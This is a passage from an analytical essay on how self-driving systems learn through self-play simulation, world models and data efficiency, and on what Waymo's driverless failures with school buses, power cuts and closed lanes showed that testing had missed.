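Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a simple simulated world, built from eight maps with a total of only 136 kilometres of road, which the software stretched, skewed and flipped to add variety. The software ran 38,400 of these worlds at once and simulated driving 360,000 times faster than real time. Each road user started at a random place, earned points for reaching its destinations, and lost points for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration, among other things. Penalty sizes varied between road users, and none could observe another's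 penalties or destination, so the network had to learn to cope with road users it couldn't predict.

Most simulated driving is uneventful, like most real driving. The training program therefore discarded up to 80% of the simulated experience and kept the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected.

In one simulated test, an obstruction forced several lanes of highway traffic into one. After about 3 million kilometres of training, cars in the leftmost lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 90 million, every car merged reliably. A company could hardly have trained cars this way on a real highway, because early in training the cars left their lanes and crashed.

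The finished network, trained without any human driving data, scored 93.8 on nuPlan, compared with about 92 for the best earlier planner. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed none of them on its driving. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles that ignored traffic lights.

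In a longer test, the network drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison favours Gigaflow because its network shared the road with copies of itself set to put safety first and didn't have to recognise pedestrians through a dirty lens. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about physical driving will require work on transferring the network to real cars.

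### Gigaflow's successors

Wu and colleagues, most of them at the simulation company Applied Intuition, addressed Gigaflow's shortage of unusual situations. Their simulator, TerraZero, takes real street maps and adds construction zones, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and other hazards. The resulting planner scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly more than Gigaflow. It also scored 70.9 on InterPlan, a test of rare and difficult scenes, where the best earlier planner scored 63.7. On a larger set of those scenes, it rarely caused a collision and lost most of its points for making too little progress.

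Other work has made simulated practice more varied or more useful. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists their own equations of motion, whereas Gigaflow uses the same equations for all three. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a planner to an unfamiliar city by self-play on the city's map, without any recordings of people driving there. *TerraTransfer* (2026) extends self-play to planners that drive from camera images, and its self-play stage uses only street maps from recorded data.

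Training among copies of itself may matter less to a driving system than getting plenty of simulated practice. *DriveZero* (2026) compared this method, called self-play, with training a single car among recorded and rule-driven traffic, and found no consistent advantage for self-play.

PlusAI also uses self-play for commercial trucking. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated highways where the company might tell 60% of the vehicles to change lanes at the same time. PlusAI starts with more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and uses self-play to add the dangerous encounters those miles lack. It also runs a separate safety check on the planner's output, because a learning system, however good, "isn't a safety case on its own".

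### Habits that work only among copies

The rules of chess are fixed, but simulated drivers trained through self-play can develop customs that no human follows. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

The driving planners for Tartu, in Estonia, developed a custom of this kind. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes 63 staged meetings between a vehicle on a main road and one waiting to join it. None ended in a collision, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of them. The researchers had set no penalty for crossing the give-way lines, and hiding the lines from the vehicles changed the outcome in only one case, so the simulated drivers had found some other way to decide who went first. A human driver on the main road, expecting to have priority, might not stop.

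Planners trained in simulation can also come to depend on how the simulated car responds to its controls. The Tartu planners made no meaningful progress in a different simulator, CARLA, until the researchers trained them with random variation in how strongly the cars responded to steering and acceleration. Moving to a real car is a bigger change than moving to another simulator.

A little human data helps planners trained in simulation learn driving customs. In the main experiment of *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7%. Planners trained without human data took about 60% as long to reach their destinations, mostly because they drove very fast. In 23% of their at-fault collisions, the impact changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles an hour, the level above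 which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 2% for planners trained with some human data. The other road users in these tests were recordings, so the results don't show whether even the improved planner can negotiate with a live human.

Waymo runs a public test of how closely simulated road users resemble real ones. A model receives about one second of a recorded scene, simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, and scores well if those simulations make the real outcome look likely. In the 2023 version, the recorded behaviour itself scores 0.722, and traffic that never moves scores 0.501. Gigaflow scores 0.619, a little over half of the way from motionless traffic to recorded behaviour, and TerraZero scores 0.632, about three-fifths of the way.

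However, a model that drives more like a human isn't necessarily safer. In the experiment with a small amount of human data, the most realistic model was trained purely by imitation on 52 days of driving, but its at-fault collision rate was more than twice that of the self-play planner, which had learned from 30 minutes of human driving.

### Generating what the sensors would detect

Testing the whole car in simulation requires camera images and lidar readings that change as the car moves. Engineers can reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions, often with Gaussian splatting, which represents the street as a cloud of small coloured blobs. They can then render it from the simulated car's position. The images degrade if the car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded, for example, the far side of a parked van. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) cites this reliance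 on recordings as the reason for instead using a world model, a generative model that produces new scenes and sensor readings in response to the car's actions.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar readings for Waymo's sensors.

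Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change what the car does, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can rearrange the scene by moving other road users, altering the road or changing the traffic lights. They can also describe what they want in words, such as snow, fog or a different time of day. Waymo has used this last method to generate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant in the road and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

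The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected. Waymo's examples include drives in Norway and Death Valley. The company regards these simulations as the most realistic and factual, because they start from real footage. A version of the model that needs less compute handles longer scenes, such as negotiating with oncoming traffic in a narrow lane.

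According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry are trained only on their makers' own driving data, so a company must encounter an event, or something like it, before it can simulate the event well. Waymo's model used general video, so it could learn about elephants from people who had filmed them. Self-driving is Narayanan's example of learning by doing, but the Waymo World Model suggests that even a driving company still had a lot to learn from other people's videos.

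Lidar is a harder test because ordinary video contains no lidar readings. The model had to learn the connection between images and laser reflections from Waymo's own data, then extend it to an elephant. Waymo could check the simulated elephant against lidar readings of a real one, but checking the tornado would be more difficult. The elephant probably doesn't need to be accurate in detail, since the car only has to avoid it. Small errors in common things, such as spray from a lorry or reflections on a wet road, could do more harm because they would affect many more tests. Waymo's announcement does not include a measure of how often its software behaves the same way in a generated scene as on the road.

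### Tesla's neural simulator

Tesla has described its world model mainly at conferences. Ashok Elluswamy, its AI chief, explained it in an October talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). According to King of Computer Media's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025), the model takes the current scene and the car's action and generates high-resolution images of what several cameras would see next. Tesla's driving network responds to those images with another action, and the cycle repeats. Tesla built the simulator because a network with a low open-loop error may still drive badly.

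Engineers can use Tesla's simulator to replay past drives or create dangerous situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. It can generate images for eight cameras at 24 frames a second, fast enough for a person to steer through the scene. In December 2025, Tesla let visitors to the NeurIPS conference drive in a generated world and gave a talk on closed-loop simulation. Tesla has also used the simulator to train its humanoid robot, Optimus. Elluswamy's June 2026 keynote, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), was about robots in general.

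Tesla presumably trains its simulator on customers' driving, which Elluswamy said amounts to 500 years of driving a day, according to Teslarati. That should include far more unusual events than Waymo's fleet has encountered, and Tesla's simulator only has to produce camera images, since its cars have no lidar. But King of Computer Media's account of Tesla's simulator contains no more evidence of accuracy than Waymo's announcement does.

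### Checking a simulator against the road

The direct way to check a simulator is to run the same software through the same situation on a road and in the simulator. Waabi, a Canadian company developing self-driving trucks, calls this pair-setting. It builds a detailed digital copy of a real drive, has the software drive in it, and measures how much the simulated path differs from the real one.

Waabi reports an average realism score of 99.7% for its simulator. TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports the company's claim that the simulator can now prove its trucks safe without running them for miles on real roads. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's chief executive, told Tech Brew (2025) that the proof requires simulated and real drives to match across "many, many, many situations that reflect reality". A high average does not establish this, because most driving is routine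 and a simulator could score very well overall while being wrong about a tyre bursting at 65 miles an hour. Each comparison also needs a real drive, so the most dangerous situations will have the fewest comparisons.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), one of a few comparisons published by researchers, tested a planner on real images and on a world model's versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. This is impressive, but if the planner decided ten times a second, its go-or-stop decision would still differ about once every ten seconds on average, perhaps when the decision was close. The comparison used only recorded scenes, so it doesn't show whether a whole simulated drive would end as the real one did.

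*Cam2Sim* (2026) compared whole drives. A driving system completed a real route in all three attempts but failed all three in an ordinary simulator. When the researchers used Gaussian splatting to make the simulated images look like the real street, it succeeded all three times. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that crude graphics can make a system that works on the road fail in simulation.

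Simulators can also get the car's motion wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) covers moves such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the way it is travelling. The researchers used a simulator to choose the safest conditions for real trials, then measured a real car under those conditions. The simulator had overstated the peak sideways acceleration by a factor of 3.5 to 11 and showed only about a tenth of the real body roll. Neither set of data looked wrong by itself, so the error appeared only when the two were compared. Ordinary driving is much gentler, but emergency swerves are among the situations companies most want to simulate.

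These checks need far fewer miles than crash statistics do, because nearly every second of a paired drive gives some information about the simulator, whereas evidence about a fatal crash rate accumulates very slowly. The miles can also be supervised or driven on a closed track. Simulation may therefore greatly reduce proof dependence, though it doesn't remove it. Road miles would show that the simulator is accurate, and the simulator would then provide most of the evidence about the car. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a simulator that matches the road in ordinary scenes also matches it in the rare ones that cause deaths.

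### Events nobody thinks to request

Even with a perfectly accurate simulator, someone would still have to decide what to simulate. TerraZero did well on InterPlan after practising among construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, which also appear in InterPlan's test scenes. The result shows that simulated practice works for hazards people can name, but it tells us much less about hazards missing from both the training and the test scenes.

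The problem is easier to see if a car's crash rate is written as a sum over kinds of situation:

crashes per mile = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + …

where *f* is how often a situation arises per mile and *p* is the chance that the car crashes in it. Engineers can estimate *p* by simulating the situation thousands of times. They need observations of real traffic to estimate *f*, since a world model can produce an elephant on every street. A situation that they leave out adds nothing to the simulated crash rate, however common or dangerous it is.

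Suppose engineers simulate 990 of the thousand kinds of situation in which the hypothetical car from earlier fails, and fix every one. Its failure rate falls from one in 10,000 miles to one in a million, a hundredfold improvement without any driving. But the car now never fails in simulation, so its record there does not reveal the other ten kinds. Each still arises once in ten million miles on average, so a fleet that drove ten million miles would encounter about six of the ten.

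Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point that a system can do well in testing and still fail in use holds for driving too. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis-prediction tool that seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, validated it, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Driving has an advantage over hospitals because millions of people already film the roads. *Dash2Sim* (2026) converts ordinary dashcam videos into closed-loop simulations, and 2,201 of its scenes, from 17 cities, passed a check that the reconstructed vehicles, objects and map fitted together. A company can therefore discover many unusual events without its own cars encountering them.

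No dashcam could have filmed in advance how driverless cars behave once there are many of them. Waymo could probably have reproduced the honking in its parking lot by simulating a few dozen of its own cars there overnight, but somebody would first have had to think of simulating a full lot.

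## Could a learner that needs less data have skipped most of the miles?

New drivers have practised for rare events even less than self-driving cars have, and they usually cope. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats how quickly people learn to drive as evidence that the world itself doesn't limit the speed of learning. Such a limit would apply to people too, yet teenagers learn within months while practising only now and then, and a few drive tolerably after 10 to 20 hours. The forecasters conclude that AI's delay comes from the learner, and that the reason is "probably something about data efficiency", meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

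They think anyone who predicts decade-long feedback loops is assuming that future AI can't become more data-efficient than current AI, or at least than people. They see no justification for this. People's data efficiency varies by orders of magnitude, so the human level would be an odd place for a universal limit. They expect AI's efficiency to rise as it gains computing power and better algorithms and contributes more to its own development.

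The comparison with teenagers is older than this dispute. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compared the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive with the millions or billions of labelled examples that driving systems needed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought machines were still very far from learning as people do. In *Learning From Observation*, he suggested that people learn quickly because they build a model of the world in their heads, starting in infancy. Teenagers prove that fast learning is possible, but they don't show how soon anyone will build a machine that can do it. Their example is therefore consistent with both LeCun's pessimism about the methods of the time and the forecasters' expectation of rapid progress.

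### Twenty hours or eighty thousand?

The dataset in Waymo's scaling study held 447,000 hours of driving, about 22,000 times a teenager's 20 hours. The size of the gap depends on when we start counting, and this figure leaves out everything the teenager learned before her first lesson.

A sixteen-year-old learning to drive can already recognise a cyclist, judge how fast a car is approaching and guess that a child may follow a ball into the road. At 14 waking hours a day, she has spent about 80,000 hours seeing and moving. Waymo's dataset contains only five to six times as many hours.

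The second count is probably too high, because it assumes that every waking hour taught her something useful for driving, even the hours she spent reading. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that a teenager can watch her parents drive for years and still won't drive well without her own time at the wheel. Those 20 hours are especially useful because she makes mistakes and an experienced driver corrects her, much as the expert corrects the learner in DAgger.

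Neither count includes evolution. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post who has taught adults to ride motorcycles doubts that data efficiency explains how quickly they learn. To take a corner, a rider has to turn the handlebars away from it, yet students do this without instruction when they look where they want to go. The commenter suspects that riding reuses circuits people already have, perhaps from birth. Another commenter, apparently one of the post's authors, instead credits transfer between tasks, since a learner on its thousandth task benefits from the previous 999. On this view, an AI that had already learned to walk in a robot's body might learn to drive as quickly as a teenager.

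If the main explanation is transfer, training on other tasks and data should close much of the gap. If it is evolution, engineers have to find a substitute, which could take a lot of computing.

The figure for Waymo is just as debatable. Its model received simplified descriptions of each scene, so it did not have to learn to see, whereas the teenager spent many of the 80,000 hours doing so. Adding the recordings that trained Waymo's perception software would raise the ratio. But 447,000 hours is how much data the researchers had, and nobody has shown that a planner needs that much. The network also has to be small enough to run quickly on the car's computer. In the formula that Baniodeh and colleagues used, a larger network can reach the same loss with fewer examples, so part of the gap may come from the hardware.

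The ratio also depends on what the system has to do. Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, started with a much easier task than Waymo's. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, an early model could soon drive around the block after training on less than 40 hours of driving in Cambridge. That is about twice as many hours as a teenager needs.

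Even a ratio of 22,000 doesn't explain a two-decade wait, because a modest test fleet could match the mileage in Waymo's dataset in less than a year. Most of the wait was for methods that could make good use of such data. The forecasters are right that the learner was the main problem, but poor data efficiency was only part of what was wrong with it.

### A licence and a taxi service

New teenage drivers can drive passably, but they crash far more often per mile than experienced adults. People tolerate this partly because new drivers have to drive to gain experience.

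Robotaxis have to meet a much higher standard than new drivers. By Waymo's count, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles. A new driver with twice the average human rate of injury crashes would have about 11 times Waymo's rate. A system that drove only as well as she does would still need roughly another tenfold cut in its crash rate to match Waymo, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan tentatively expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to take about as much work as the last.

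A fault in a teenager's driving affects one car, not the thousands that run Waymo's software. She also keeps improving for years after her test, driving unsupervised on public roads. In that sense, human driving skill depends on deployment too, which makes teenagers an awkward example for the forecasters.

Her handling of rare situations helps their case more. At the average speed in Waymo's dataset, 20 hours of lessons cover 250 miles. The hypothetical car from earlier meets a situation it can't handle about once every 10,000 miles, so a learner has about a 1 in 40 chance of meeting one during her lessons. If a police officer later waves her through a red light, she knows what to do because she knows what police officers are for. Broad knowledge can therefore replace driving experience in rare situations, where that experience accumulates most slowly.

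### Knowledge from outside driving

Developers have begun to give cars some of this knowledge. NVIDIA built its driving model Alpamayo 1 on a vision-language model, a type of AI that learns from both images and text. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, takes in video from several cameras, and produces a path for the car and a written explanation of its reasons. Even with this background knowledge, it trained on 80,000 hours of driving, probably selected from more than a million, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026).

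A research group called KE:SAI trained a model with 68 million parameters on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, in under a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The model beat Alpamayo 1 in a simulator called AlpaSim, despite training on about one forty-fourth as much driving data.

Much of the method is meant to stop the network from taking shortcuts. A network given the car's current speed can predict most human driving by assuming the speed will stay the same, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A network given points along the planned route may steer towards them even when one lies off the road. KE:SAI therefore trained the network to interpret camera images first, then added the speed, and added the route points last. In that final stage, three-quarters of the examples still contained no route points. With the same amount of computation,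 this schedule worked better than supplying the points as soon as the network began learning to plan.

KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of scenes made for AlpaSim, which may have given its model an unfair advantage in this comparison. All six of its tests were benchmarks, and 1,800 hours is still 90 times what a teenager needs. But the result suggests that a good part of the industry's need for data comes from how it trains its networks.

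*DriveZero* describes a planner trained without imitating human drivers. The researchers merged several general-purpose vision models into one, using raw images without driving-specific labels. Separately, they trained a teacher model by trial and error in simulations built from recorded drives, then used it to train a camera-based planner. The planner achieved the best results to date on three benchmarks, one of them closed-loop. The simulations still took their streets and traffic from recorded drives, so the method reduces the need for demonstrations more than the need for data.

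Waymo's experience suggests a limit to what general knowledge can do. Its Gemini-trained model only provides hints to the driving software, because Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning. General video has still helped Waymo through Genie 3, the model behind its simulator.

### Cities the software has never driven in

Moving a system to a new city is a more practical test of data efficiency, because the developer can measure how much local driving the system needs in addition to its earlier training.

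Wayve tested software trained in Britain on American roads, where it had to drive on the right for the first time. It did worse at first, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. After 500 hours, which Wayve collected in eight weeks, its performance was approaching its level in Britain. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that training on British, American and German driving together worked better in every country than training on local driving alone. Five hundred hours is very little compared with Waymo's dataset, but a British driver visiting America adapts in far less time.

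Wayve later tried to do without local training. EVMagz reports that the company's software completed drives in Japan from the first day. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model through 90 cities on three continents in 90 days, without retraining or detailed maps. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities (about 13), and only sparse data from partners in another 47%.

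By February 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to a Wayve statement published by one of the company's investors, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Wayve calls this "zero-shot" driving, meaning that it did not adjust the model for a city before driving there. A city can meet that definition even if the training data included some of its streets. People also supervised the driving on the 90-city tour. A list of cities shows that the software can cope with unfamiliar roads, but how often the supervisors had to take over would be better evidence of whether it could drive there alone.

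*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* shows more precisely what local knowledge consists of. The researchers trained a planner on human driving in Boston and tested it in simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its destination in 42% of nine-second scenes and left the road in 36%. They then had it practise among copies of itself on a map of Singapore, with local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. After this practice, it succeeded in about 92% of scenes and left the road in under 1%. Adding 3,200 scenes of real Singaporean driving to the training improved results only modestly further. Practising in simulated Boston helped much less than practising on the Singapore map.

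*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* does not claim that the planner is ready for the road. The simulation left out perception, and a map contains few of a city's driving customs. But the result suggests that the forecasters' argument left out a point in favour of their conclusion. The planner took a billion simulated steps to adapt, or roughly 28,000 hours of driving at ten steps a second, which is far more practice than any teenager needs. Those steps took only 72 hours of graphics-processor time. A system that can practise with so little computing doesn't need to match human data efficiency to avoid most of the real miles.

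### How quickly Waymo opens a city

Waymo now expands much faster than it used to. An Electrek writer remembers the company testing in its first market for "what felt like half a decade" before it fully removed the safety drivers.

The time between Waymo's first driverless trips in a city and its first public riders there is easier to measure. In November 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow within weeks. Waymo opened those four cities to riders in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported in early July that Waymo's cars were driverless in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to riders on September 1, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026).

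| Area | First driverless trips | First public service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | 2017 | October 2020 | About 3 years |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | August 2023 (first paid rides) | 17 months |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | Late 2025 | February 2026 | Up to 3 months |
| Denver, San Diego, Tampa | By early July 2026 | September 2026 | At least 8 weeks |

The table exaggerates the improvement, because Waymo now admits riders in stages. Waymo opened to everyone in Phoenix in October 2020, and in San Antonio and Tampa on October 14, 2026. Measured to those dates, San Antonio took about ten months and Tampa at least three, which is still much quicker than Phoenix.

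Some of the gain probably comes from software that has less to learn. Waymo says it compares the car's performance in each new city with an established baseline, adjusts the software where necessary, and finds fewer local peculiarities each time. But the company also has more cars and money than in 2017, and it has help running its fleets. In Dallas, for example, it hired the car-rental company Avis to manage the vehicles (Waymo 2025). A larger fleet can also cover the same local miles in fewer weeks, so miles per city would measure learning better than months. The times in the table also start only after Waymo has judged the software good enough to drive alone, and most of the local learning should be over by then.

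Legal permission has not sped up in the same way, so it accounts for more of the wait as the software needs less time to learn each city. In November 2025, Understanding AI's *Waymo’s next five cities are all in red states* noted that the new driverless cities were all in Texas or Florida, where the rules are favourable, and did not include Washington, where Waymo had been testing for months. According to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, Waymo's co-chief executive said in early 2026 that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to paid rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

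### Miles that an efficient learner would still have to drive

The forecasters' reply greatly weakens the argument that AI must be deployed to learn. People can become competent drivers in a few hundred miles, and cars are getting more of their skill from general images, other cities and simulation, none of which requires a driverless car. The reply's main weakness is that it treats the whole feedback loop as a matter of learning.

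A learner that needs less data could have skipped some of the driving needed to discover faults, but not all of it. A car with broad knowledge would make fewer strange mistakes. Most people know not to honk beside apartments in the middle of the night, and if Waymo's cars had understood this, the company wouldn't have needed a full parking lot and angry neighbours to discover the problem. A more efficient learner could also correct a fault after one example instead of hundreds. But its engineers would still need that example, and they couldn't tell in advance which mistakes its general knowledge would fail to prevent.

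A learner that needed less data would still need almost as many miles to prove that it was safe. An examiner can license a teenager after a short test because she resembles millions of earlier drivers, whose crash rates are well known. A new kind of machine that passed the same test after 20 hours of practice would have no such record, however safe it was.

The legal requirements don't shrink for a fast learner either. California requires 50,000 miles per testing phase, 200 times the distance a teenager covers in 20 hours. In the made-up schedule of tenfold rounds, a car that had learned everything before the first round would still finish its 100-million-mile round eight years later. The developer and regulators might take bigger steps if the car had an excellent early record, which would shorten the wait, but they would be accepting more risk on less evidence.

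## What did driverless operation reveal that testing had missed?

In August 2026 Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the claim, wrote that a self-driving system "only truly matures when it is solely responsible for the driving task". In the same text, it concedes that nobody can find every edge case on the road and recommends simulation to find some of the rarest ones first. These claims could all be true if roads and simulators reveal different failures.

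Most of Waymo's failures since 2024 were things a tester could have thought of, and several would have happened just as easily with a person in the driver's seat.

### A parking lot and a power cut

On July 28, 2024, Waymo's cars began honking in a San Francisco lot where they waited and recharged between rides. One neighbour told reporters that the noise woke him at about four in the morning, according to ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024). A feature meant to prevent low-speed collisions made a car honk when another vehicle backed towards it. This is useful and rare on an ordinary street, but it set off chain reactions in a lot full of Waymo cars, as heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes.

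A fault like this gets worse quickly as cars are added. Two cars make one pair that can honk at each other, ten make 45 pairs and 40 make 780. A team testing two or three prototypes would probably never have noticed the problem, and a test driver who parked by hand would have hidden it. Simulating a full lot would have exposed it if anyone had thought to try. Waymo was still adjusting the software to stop the noise in mid-August, and residents still heard honking after at least two updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

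A more serious problem came on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars that stopped at the dead lights with their hazard lights blinking, some of them in the middle of intersections.

Waymo had prepared for dead traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution that dated from the early days of the service. With so many lights out, too many requests came in at once, and some cars sat in the road waiting for an answer.

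This can happen suddenly. Suppose ten remote workers each need half a minute per question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 questions a minute come in, few cars wait long. If 25 come in, the queue grows by five a minute, even though the cars drive as well as before. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait about five minutes.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, and that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the system treats every car as independent. The power cut also took down mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of cars could freeze in the same way during an earthquake or a fire.

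California has frequent power cuts, so Waymo could have foreseen a large one. Waymo is right that human supervision can hide a problem in this case. Supervised driving would have been a poor way to find the weakness, because a test driver would have driven through the junction without waiting for the remote worker. But Waymo could have found it without running driverless cars in a blackout, by sending its remote workers several thousand made-up questions in an hour, much as web companies test whether their servers can handle many users at once.

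Waymo paused the service during the outage. Within three days it was revising its emergency plans and sending its cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark junctions. It will be hard to tell whether these changes are enough until there is another outage of the same size.

### Emergency crews and an empty seat

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged dozens of cases that year in which driverless cars from Cruise and Waymo got in its crews' way. A firefighter who needs a car moved normally shouts at the driver. That works when a test driver is at the wheel, so years of supervised driving probably taught the companies little about how fire crews and empty cars would interact.

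This is the best example of a failure that depended on having no one in the driver's seat. A simulator wouldn't have helped much unless its designers already knew how firefighters behave around a driverless car. A staged exercise with a real fire crew on a closed course could have shown them, without putting anyone's house at risk. By December 2025, as part of its remedy, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars.

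Problems with the emergency services continued, though the empty seat doesn't explain all of them. In one case, a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then hid the officer from the car, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most human drivers would remember that the officer was still there. Engineers could easily have tested this by putting a simulated van in front of a simulated officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, 2026, and filed a recall about two weeks later. (A recall of this kind usually means new software, and no car has to go back to a garage.)

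### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. Waymo's software followed this rule, and it also had a feature to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

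This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Most cars received the new software in mid-September, and the first case that Waymo later traced to it was on September 22. So Waymo introduced the fault with an update, and it was not an old weakness that had taken millions of miles to expose.

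Outsiders found much of the evidence. Also on September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side while students were getting off. News coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation. NHTSA's summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), says earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Austin's school district then reviewed the video from its own buses and found 20 violations since the first week of classes in August, none of which its bus drivers had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. If any of those came before September, the update can't be the whole explanation.

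Encounters with school buses are easy to foresee, but supervised driving might still have been slow to catch the fault. Waymo knows of 12 citations over about seven weeks, or one for every 1.2 million miles. A supervised fleet of 200 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take two months to cover that distance. The fault would have shown up somewhat sooner, since the police don't cite every violation. Simulation looks like the better method. Waymo had been driving past school buses for years and could have replayed recordings of those encounters with the new software before releasing it. It may well have done so, in which case the tests missed the circumstances that triggered the fault.

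Waymo sent out a fix between November 5 and 17, eight weeks after the first case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus. It considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) show that this time a person made the mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car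 did.

Austin had counted 24 violations by the middle of that month, according to School Transportation News. Waymo worked with the district to record buses with different light patterns, and said its performance had improved materially. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, counted at least two failed attempts at a fix and objected that Waymo kept driving near schoolchildren in the meantime.

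Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. On November 9, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, noting that most of the incidents came after Waymo said every car had it (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

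### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are about as foreseeable as school buses. Waymo had driven its cars on freeways with test drivers for years before it opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. But on April 11, 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone, and on April 19 five more cars did the same. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled planned closures.

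Then on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to software that didn't recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software also prioritised the wrong one of two sensible aims.

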